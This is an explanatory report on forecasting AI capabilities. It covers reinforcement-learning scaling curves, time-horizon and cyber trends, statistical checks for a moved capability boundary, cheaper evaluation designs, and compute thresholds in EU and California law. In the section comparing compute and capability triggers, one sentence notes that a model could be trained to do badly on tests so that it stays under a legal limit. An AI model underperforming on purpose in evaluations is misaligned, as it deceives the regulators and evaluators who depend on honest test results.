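Developers are using more compute for reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip), or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3.

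Khatri and colleagues fitted the score during a training run with the formula

R(G) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/G)^B)

where G is the number of GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning so far. R0 is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, and M is the point at which the model has made half of its total gain. A larger B makes the curve steeper around that point. Plotted against the logarithm of G, this is the same S-curve that Zhang and colleagues use for the boundary. It describes one model during one run, however, whereas the boundary describes the best few per cent of many finished models.

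In the main run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of 1,000 problems held back from the training set 16 times. They left out the scores from roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because those scores made the fits unstable. They then fitted the curve to scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, they fitted the curve to scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. In both cases the later scores lay close to the predicted curve.

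These are good results, but the extrapolations cover only a factor of two or three in compute. If a run is already near its ceiling, a forecast of no further change would also be nearly right. For example, if a model starts at 0.30, has a ceiling of 0.60, reaches the halfway point at 4,000 GPU-hours and has B = 1, its score rises by only 0.01 between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. That is less than the ±0.02 error margin that Khatri and colleagues found for the ceiling when they repeated a run three times.

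The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so scores on an outside test such as MATH Lvl 5 may follow a different curve. In runs with small batches (few problems per training step), scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising. A forecast based only on the validation curve would have wrongly predicted further gains on the outside tests.

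### Which choices changed the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues varied the training method one choice at a time, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Change to the training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Calculate the model's final layer with more precise numbers | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Replace DAPO, a common formula for the updates, with CISPO or GSPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Use more problems in each step | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
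| Raise the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Train the larger Scout model | Much higher ceiling; it passes the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute |
| Keep generating answers while the model updates | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Change how rewards are rescaled | Little difference |

The gain from using more precise numbers shows that a small technical change can easily make a forecast wrong. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these differences disrupt the training updates. A curve fitted to a run without the more precise numbers would have predicted a ceiling of 0.52, and more data from that run would only have made the forecast look more certain.

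Changes that raise the ceiling can also give worse results early on. A developer who compared batch sizes or answer lengths in short runs might choose the option that performs worse in a long one. To avoid this, Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to each short run and compare the predicted ceilings.

They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time. This time, most versions, including the one without the more precise numbers, reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. The size of a choice's effect therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, so a forecaster can't add up the gains from separate experiments to predict what next year's combination will achieve.

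### An S-curve or a straight line?

Early in a run, an S-curve can look almost exactly like a straight line on a plot against the logarithm of compute. The invented run above gives these scores, beside a straight line through its first three points:

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
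| 32,000 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 64,000 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The two forecasts differ by 0.01 at twice the compute of the last fitted point, and ordinary variation between runs would hide that difference. They differ by 0.07 at eight times the compute, where the straight line has passed the true ceiling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and a second on mathematics and some programming. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the early scores very well and were often nearly indistinguishable, so those scores gave little indication of which model would level off. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other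 model's gains levelled off, and the S-curve better predicted its average score and its results on several tests, including MATH500 and AIME.

Unlike Khatri and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues checked their forecasts on outside tests. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for programming and planning. An average is easier to predict because some of the errors in individual tests cancel out.

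*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) provides a third check by applying Khatri and colleagues' formula to self-play, in which a model helps to generate its own practice. Removing the last 30 per cent of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 per cent. If the data points were evenly spaced, though, this is like extending a curve to about 1.4 times the compute, which is an easier test than doubling it. The paper recommends using fitted curves alongside long runs, not instead of them.

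### Longer pre-training can make the second axis steeper

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* goes further and tries to predict the gain from reinforcement learning before it starts. Most of its experiments use small language models that learn chess from records of human games and then practise on puzzles. The runs were too short to show where scores would level off, except for a model with 20 million parameters, so the forecast uses a straight line:

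R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the loss after pre-training, N the number of parameters and T the number of pre-training tokens. C_RL is reinforcement-learning compute in FLOP, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

Loss predicted the ranking of the models well, and models with lower loss almost always finished higher. The absolute rank correlation was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10^20 FLOP. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

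This could help explain why the MATH Lvl 5 boundary rose mainly at high compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 0.05 to the score of a briefly pre-trained model and 0.10 to that of a model with much longer pre-training. If developers increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold, the scores rise by 0.10 and 0.20. The boundary rises at both levels of compute, but twice as much at the higher one.

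Extending the law from chess to the leaderboard is a large step. The law predicted held-out runs well given their true pre-training loss, but all of those runs shared one recipe. To forecast the boundary, someone would need to know how much reinforcement learning other developers will do, which many do not publish, and how good their methods will be. Reinforcement-learning curves are therefore more useful to a developer deciding whether to extend a run than to someone predicting what the whole field will achieve.

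### Compute among frontier models

Zhang and colleagues found that frontier models' scores rose with pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Lvl 5 or mock AIME problems. This difference matches the leaderboard results, but the evidence is weaker, partly because developers often haven't published the training compute of frontier models. The source of the data is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues credit Epoch AI in the text but the company Artificial Analysis and the website LifeArchitect.ai in the caption under the plots.

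Errors in the compute figures tend to flatten any trend, but they probably don't fully explain the mathematics result, because similar errors did not hide the trend on GPQA Diamond. Two other explanations are more plausible. Models may have had little room to improve on MATH Lvl 5, and training in long written reasoning may have lifted some models with modest pre-training compute above larger ones without that training.

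The rise on GPQA Diamond may not be due to compute alone either. Frontier models with more compute are usually newer, so they also tend to have better training recipes. A model with ten times the compute but last year's recipe might score below the curve.

### A trend that changed slope and then held

When compute is a poor predictor, forecasters can plot the record against time instead. This trend combines everything that raises the record: larger training runs, better recipes and more inference compute. It can therefore continue even if one of these stalls, as long as another speeds up. The trend does not show what a developer with a fixed budget can achieve.

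The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, provides examples of such a trend both failing and working. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. At 8 points a year, the record would have reached about 154 by September 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. A forecast based on the old rate would have been 13 points too low, which is nearly a year of progress at the new rate.

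The new slope has predicted scores much better. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, one point below Astra's score. Epoch AI estimated the slope from data up to December 2025, so most of that period tests the slope on new data. Epoch AI's later estimate, which uses data up to September 2026, is almost the same, at 14 points a year since September 2024.

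Covering many tests makes the index easier to forecast, since a jump on one of them moves the average only a little. But Epoch AI located the April 2024 change of slope with hindsight. At the time, there were no later scores to show that the old trend had ended.

### A cyber trend that was too slow twice

The UK's AI Security Institute first estimated that the ability of AI systems to carry out cyber tasks on their own doubled every 8 months, and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. The institute reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that newer models did better than the revised trend predicted.

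Over two years, doubling every 8 months gives an eightfold increase, while doubling every 4.7 months gives a 34-fold one. An organisation that planned its defences around the slower trend would be badly underprepared for the faster one.

A single result above the trend line does not show that the slope has changed again. A model that performs at twice the predicted level is 4.7 months ahead of the revised trend. If later models also perform at twice the predicted level, there was one jump and the old pace continues. If they exceed the prediction by a growing factor, the pace has increased. Distinguishing these cases requires results from further releases, and the two forecasts diverge in the meantime.

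### A trend that depends on where it starts

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times for different starting years. The table applies them to GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025.

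| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 7 hours | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 9 hours | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours | 61 hours |

All three trends come from the same series of measurements, but their forecasts for one year ahead differ by a factor of almost five. Fitting a trend to a longer period uses more data but includes years when progress was slower, while a trend fitted to a shorter period reflects current practice better but can be changed by a few unusually strong models.

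Later results showed that the slowest forecast was too low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that it tested in March. The 196-day trend predicts only 13 hours for August.

Choosing between the faster trends is harder because METR changed its method after measuring GPT-5. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. GPT-5's 214 minutes comes from before the correction, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours from after it. Without the correction, the figure for Opus 4.6 might have been as much as 15 hours, which is what the 89-day trend predicted. The corrected figure is halfway between the forecasts of 9 and 15 hours. Someone who compared the old figure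 with the new one could have mistaken the correction for a slowdown in progress.

The correction affects the slope much less than it affects a single comparison. At a doubling time of 89 days, two years contain about 8.2 doublings. Lowering only the last value by 20 per cent removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. The choice of starting year changes the doubling time far more.

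METR also has too few long tasks. It considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and even the slowest trend would have taken a model from 12 hours to 16 in less than three months. Since the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, it can't show whether progress has kept to the 89-day trend, slowed or sped up. If METR's newest results bunched near 16 hours, ability could appear to have plateaued when the tasks had become too short to measure it.

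## How should someone who monitors capabilities detect and handle a moved boundary?

Forecasts often miss a change of pace until later results expose it, so anyone who relies on a capability boundary needs a routine for noticing when it has moved. A developer's planners, a government testing institute or a regulator could all use the same one:

1. Fix the test conditions: the problems, the worked examples in the prompt, the marking program, the limit on answer length and the number of attempts.
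2. Fit the boundary to one period's models, leaving a random part of them out of the fit.
3. Run the same test on new models, chosen without regard to how well they are likely to score.
4. Count how many score above the old curve, overall and within each range of compute.
5. If too many do, find the cause before changing the curve.

Step 1 matters because a change in test conditions can look like progress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that switching between testing programs can shift a score by more than 5 points, and that repeated runs can differ by 1 to 3 points. A change of software could therefore produce most of the rise seen in the MATH boundary in a typical quarter, which was about 7 points. An easy safeguard is to re-run about ten old models at every check. If their scores have changed by more than ordinary variation, the test conditions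 have changed too.

### How many models above the curve are too many?

Of 200 new models, about 4 should score above a 98 per cent boundary. If the models were independent, the chance of finding exactly k above it would be

Pr(k) = choose(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200 − k)

Adding these terms gives the chance of reaching any given count. The last column of the table shows this chance when the boundary has moved so far that 5 per cent of new models exceed it, which is about the share that did so on MATH Lvl 5 in the rolling test.

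| Models above the curve, out of 200 | Chance if nothing has changed | Chance if 5% now exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 21% | 94% |
| 8 or more | 4.9% | 79% |
| 10 or more | 0.7% | 55% |
| 12 or more | 0.1% | 30% |

An alarm set at 10 rarely goes off by chance, but it would miss a rise like the one on MATH nearly half the time. Setting it at 8 detects more real rises but gives a false alarm in one check out of twenty. Testing more models works better than either setting. With 400 models, an alarm set at 16 keeps the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent and detects about 85 per cent of such rises.

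The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. Someone who checks six tests every quarter makes 24 checks a year, and even with an alarm threshold of 10, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in six. A single alarm therefore justifies investigating but not refitting.

The table assumes that 2 per cent of models were already above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues' fitted curves usually have fewer models above them than that, so the models held back in step 2 give a better starting figure. Shuffling the models' dates also gives one. When the independent reanalysis in *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR* did this, 1.7 per cent of models were above the MATH curve but only 0.75 per cent were above the IFEval curve. On IFEval, a monitor should therefore expect 1 or 2 models out of 200 above the curve if the boundary has not moved,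 and the chance of seeing 6 or more would be less than 1 per cent.

Doing the same count within compute ranges can show a rise among large models that isn't visible in the overall figure, but each range contains fewer models. In a range with 30 models, 3 or more would exceed the curve by chance about 2 per cent of the time, and 4 or more would do so about 0.3 per cent of the time.

### When the models share a base

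Models descended from the same base model tend to succeed or fail together, because they inherit the same knowledge and weaknesses. In the leaderboard's last period, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2 7B together had 515 new descendants.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m the number per base model, and ρ the correlation between two descendants of the same base in whether they exceed the curve. Suppose 200 models come from ten base models with 20 descendants each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number of models is 200 / 2.9, or about 69. Finding 10 of the 200 models above the curve is then only as strong as evidence as finding 3 or 4 out of 69 independent models. If the boundary has not moved, the chance of 3 or more is 16 per cent and of 4 or more 5 per cent,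 so the alarm is much weaker than it first appeared.

Counting by base model avoids having to guess ρ, which nobody knows in advance. If 7 of the 10 models above the curve descend from one base model with 40 new descendants, then only 3 of the other 160 models exceed the curve. That is 1.9 per cent, the rate expected if the boundary had not moved, so something is unusual about that base model but there is no sign of a general rise. If the 10 came from seven base models instead, removing any one of them would leave most of the excess.

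To estimate the margin of error for the share above the curve, a monitor can draw base models at random with replacement, keep all the descendants of each one drawn, and recalculate the share. The spread of the results over a thousand repeats shows how much the share depends on which base models happened to be popular. This margin is still rough if there are only a handful of base models.

### Finding the cause

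Coverage figures alone can't distinguish better post-training from leaked problems or a change in base models, so a monitor needs other evidence.

A monitor should first check who made the models above the curve. One model far above the curve is no reason to move it. Models from many developers are better evidence of a real improvement, but only if the developers worked independently. If ten teams fine-tuned on the same public dataset, or merged the same strong model into their own, their results count as one piece of evidence. Model descriptions on Hugging Face often list datasets and parent models, so the monitor can often check for shared sources.

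Comparing old and new descendants of the same base model also helps identify why the boundary moved. If the newer descendants are no better than the older ones, but many descendants of a newly released base model are above the curve, the likely cause is better pre-training.

Scores on related tests give more evidence of whether an improvement is real. A better way of solving mathematics problems should raise scores on other mathematics tests with similar conditions, whereas leaked MATH problems would mainly raise scores on MATH. The tests need to measure the same skill, because MMLU-Pro scores can stay flat even when mathematical ability improves. Practice with a common answer format can raise scores on several tests at once, so agreement between tests is stronger evidence when their formats differ.

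Fresh problems are the best check on leaks, if there are enough of them. On 100 new problems, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so comparing one old model with one new one can't confirm a 7-point rise. Testing many old and new models on the same problems works better, since an unusually hard set lowers both groups' scores. Even if the new models keep their whole lead on fresh problems, training on similar problems could explain that lead.

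| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Old models' scores rise when re-run | Changed test conditions | Re-score everything under one set of conditions |
| One isolated model far above the curve | Overfitting, leak or error | Keep the curve and examine the model |
| The excess comes from one new base model | Better pre-training, or a leak into it | Try fresh problems; report that base separately |
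| Many independent developers; related tests and fresh problems agree | Better recipes | Refit |
| Many developers, but the lead shrinks on fresh problems | Leaked test items | Replace the test |

In practice, an alarm will often have more than one cause. For instance, new models might keep half their lead on fresh problems. In that case, too, the new curve should be fitted to results on the fresh problems.

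### Refitting on part of the budget

A refit should use only models from after the change. Testing every new model is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose a subset. They take a model's parameter count as the cost of testing it, which makes one 70-billion-parameter model as expensive as ten with 7 billion. The budget is α per cent of the cost of testing all the period's models. (Parameter count is a poorer guide to cost for reasoning models, which can write many times more tokens per answer.)

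Their method, balanced I-optimal design, looks for the models whose compute values fix the curve most precisely. The boundary y0 + L × σ(a + bz) has four unknown numbers. For a model with log-compute z, the method calculates how far the curve would move at that point if each of the four changed slightly:

j(z) = [1, σ, Lσ(1 − σ), Lσ(1 − σ)z]

where σ stands for σ(a + bz). On the earlier example curve with a ceiling of 0.80, raising L by 0.01 lifts the curve by 0.0067 at 10^24 FLOP but by only 0.0011 at 10^22. High-compute models therefore help most in estimating the ceiling, and low-compute models help most with the floor.

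The information matrix adds up these effects over the selected set of models, S:

M(S) = Σ j(z) j(z)ᵀ

The more a set of models constrains the four numbers, the larger this matrix is, and the smaller its inverse. The inverse gives the predictive variance, which measures how uncertain the curve's height remains at a given compute:

v(z) = j(z)ᵀ M(S)⁻¹ j(z)

I-optimal design minimizes the average of v, here over the midpoints of the compute ranges. A curve with four unknown numbers needs at least four different compute values, and descendants of one base model fix the curve at only one point, however many a monitor tests. Zhang and colleagues add a tiny constant to the matrix's diagonal so that it is always invertible.

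The "balanced" part is a bonus for spreading the models out:

bonus = λ × Σ log(n_b + ε)

where n_b is the number of selected models in compute range b, ε is a small constant, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. Because of the logarithm, a second model in a range adds about 0.69 to the sum, while a twenty-first adds only 0.05.

The selection is greedy because trying every possible subset would take far too long. It starts with models at the two ends of the compute range and, where available, up to two near the steepest part of the curve. It fits a rough boundary to their scores, then adds whichever model within the remaining budget brings the largest gain per parameter. It updates the matrix and repeats this step until the budget runs out or no model would help. An optional last pass swaps selected models for unselected ones where that improves the result. After the starting set, the method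 uses only each candidate's compute and size, so it can't favour models that scored well.

Zhang and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of the full budget recovers nearly the same boundaries, and that 5 per cent is enough on GPQA and MUSR. *A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers*, another part of the independent reanalysis, measured the average distance between each reduced-budget curve and the full-data curve. It also tried choosing models at random with the same budget.

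| Test | I-optimal, 5% of cost | I-optimal, 20% | Random, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.081 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| BBH | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.017 |
| GPQA | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| MUSR | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Average | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

The saving is real, but it doesn't seem to come from the I-optimal selection. Random selection had a lower average error at 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the full budget. The result on MATH counts most against the I-optimal method, because the MATH boundary most needs refitting. With 20 per cent of the budget, the I-optimal curve was off by 4.4 points, more than half of the rise that the rolling test implied for three months.

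This may be because the variance formula suits a curve through the average, which every model helps to estimate. A 98th-percentile curve depends mostly on the few best models, and a small selection may miss them. However, the figures for random selection are averages of three draws, and a single draw could do worse. Drawing models at random within each compute range would keep the selection balanced across compute without relying on the formula, although the reanalysis did not test this.

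A curve fitted with only part of the budget is also a poor baseline for detecting the next boundary shift. With 20 per cent of the budget, the average coverage error on the following period's models was 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the full budget.

### Predicting scores instead of measuring them

Another way to save money is to run a few tests on each model and predict its other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, at Microsoft Research, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 tests, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Two underlying factors explained more than 90 per cent of the variation between models in every complete block of scores they examined. The larger factor is roughly general ability, and the smaller one separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

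Their program, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to logits. It then predicts each missing score by adding an overall level, adjustments for the model and the test, and a correction from the two factors. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the most informative tests to run. A set of five (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) recovered a model's known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five, which includes MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had a median error of 4.55 points. They chose each set using the same scores they used to measure its error, so the errors would probably be larger for a new collection of models.

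A harder trial predicted scores for 27 newer models, using for each only data from models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that improvement comes from counting the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, of which ten are known, a third of the errors are zero, so the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20.

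Predictions like these can't replace the test whose boundary is in question, because they rely on past relationships between tests, and a boundary that moves on one test alone breaks those relationships. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions for new models were worse when the data contained only much older ones, as it would just after a jump. Predictions were more reliable when many models had taken the test, another test tracked it closely, and the data included a similar model. They used such signals to pick out the most trustworthy fifth of predictions, which had a median error of 1.8 points.

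Prediction errors can help trace the cause of an alarm. A MATH score 5 points above its prediction is ordinary. If a model scores 20 points above its prediction on MATH but close to its predictions on other mathematics benchmarks, leaked test questions are a serious possibility.

### When only a full run will do

Testing a model on only part of a test also saves money, and this matters most for agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run on 50 software-engineering tasks, and $2,829 for the most expensive run on a test of general assistance.

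Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved. The information a task provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and 0.09 at 10 per cent. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks, and the remaining tasks ranked agents much as the full tests did. On another benchmark, only 4 of 65 tasks were in the range, too few for a stable ranking.

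The reduced tests predicted agents' rankings better than their scores. Across five ways of separating old agents from new ones, the best selection methods kept an average rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full tests, but the share of score variation they explained fell from 90 per cent to 54 per cent in the worst case. Because a capability boundary is made of scores, the reduced tests are unreliable for monitoring it.

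Ndzomga recommends full runs when starting a new test, for occasional checks on drift, after a large jump in capability, and when a test may be saturated. Full runs are necessary after a jump because it changes which tasks are of medium difficulty. They are also necessary for any claim about absolute ability, including a claim that a boundary has moved.

The coverage check depends only on whether each model is above the curve, so a small random sample of problems can rule out models far below it. Suppose the curve is at 0.54 and a model solves 30 of 100 problems drawn at random from MATH Lvl 5. Its score is 0.24 below the curve, about five standard errors, so running the other 1,224 problems would almost certainly not put it above the curve. Only models that score near or above the curve then need full runs. The sample must be random because a set of medium-difficulty problems would give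 a score on a different scale.

### Compute thresholds in law

Two laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations.

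Both California and the EU count post-training compute toward their thresholds. California's total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the EU, developers must include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The total counted under either law is therefore larger than the pre-training compute on the horizontal axis of a capability boundary. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training crosses the EU threshold once its other countable compute exceeds about 11 per cent of that amount.

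Counting post-training compute catches developers who raise scores with very long reinforcement learning, but it does little about improvements that need hardly any compute. DeepSeek-V3-Base's total compute is only about a third of the EU threshold and less than 4% of California's, even including the reinforcement learning that made it so much better at AIME.

The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model has the same weakness. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that downloaded DeepSeek-V3-Base and repeated that reinforcement learning would use less than 5 per cent of the original compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as an indicative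 test for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The figure is a poor indicator of capability changes from this kind of reinforcement learning.

When a boundary rises at fixed compute, more capable models can stay under a fixed compute threshold. On the example curve, the boundary at 10^25 FLOP is 0.71. After a new recipe with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, models reach 0.71 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with that recipe on any amount of compute between these two figures can score at least 0.71 without triggering the rule. To keep the same score at the threshold, legislators would have to divide the threshold by 5. On a test whose boundary hasn't moved, the old threshold would still correspond to the same score.

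According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the dangers that the Californian law addresses include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and models that escape their developer's control. Neither law is about mathematics tests. A rise on MATH Lvl 5 shows that methods that need little compute can move a boundary quickly, but it doesn't show that the boundaries for these dangerous abilities have moved. Showing that would require fitting the same kind of curve to tests of those abilities.

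### Compute or tested capability?

The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that it works before anyone has tested the model. A developer can estimate 6 × N × D while planning the training run, and careless testing can't lower the estimate. Outsiders may be able to check it against hardware records. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the factors for consideration under SB 53 include how complex it is to determine whether a model is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute also gives some warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

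The argument for a trigger based on tested capability is that the law is meant to regulate capability. Such a trigger would respond to distillation, better data and reinforcement learning that uses little compute, and it would exempt a large model with no dangerous abilities. But test scores depend on the conditions, so a developer who wanted to stay below a limit could test with a small token budget or train the model to do badly. Capability tests also come late, since they can't be run until the model exists.

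Compute is better suited to deciding which models to test first than to deciding which duties finally apply. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to run standard tests under fixed conditions, and the results would determine the developer's further duties. The threshold can then be fairly low, because a harmless model above it only has to be tested, while a dangerous model below it may go unnoticed. Models below the threshold would still need some spot checks, particularly small ones distilled from strong models.

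A regulator could set the filter by choosing a worrying score and finding the compute at which the boundary reaches it, then repeat the calculation after every confirmed alarm. The figure would need a safety margin for the few models that exceed the boundary even when it hasn't moved. Public data can't support this calculation at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the largest base models in the leaderboard data used about a tenth of that. Regulators would need compute figures and test results from the developers of the largest closed models.
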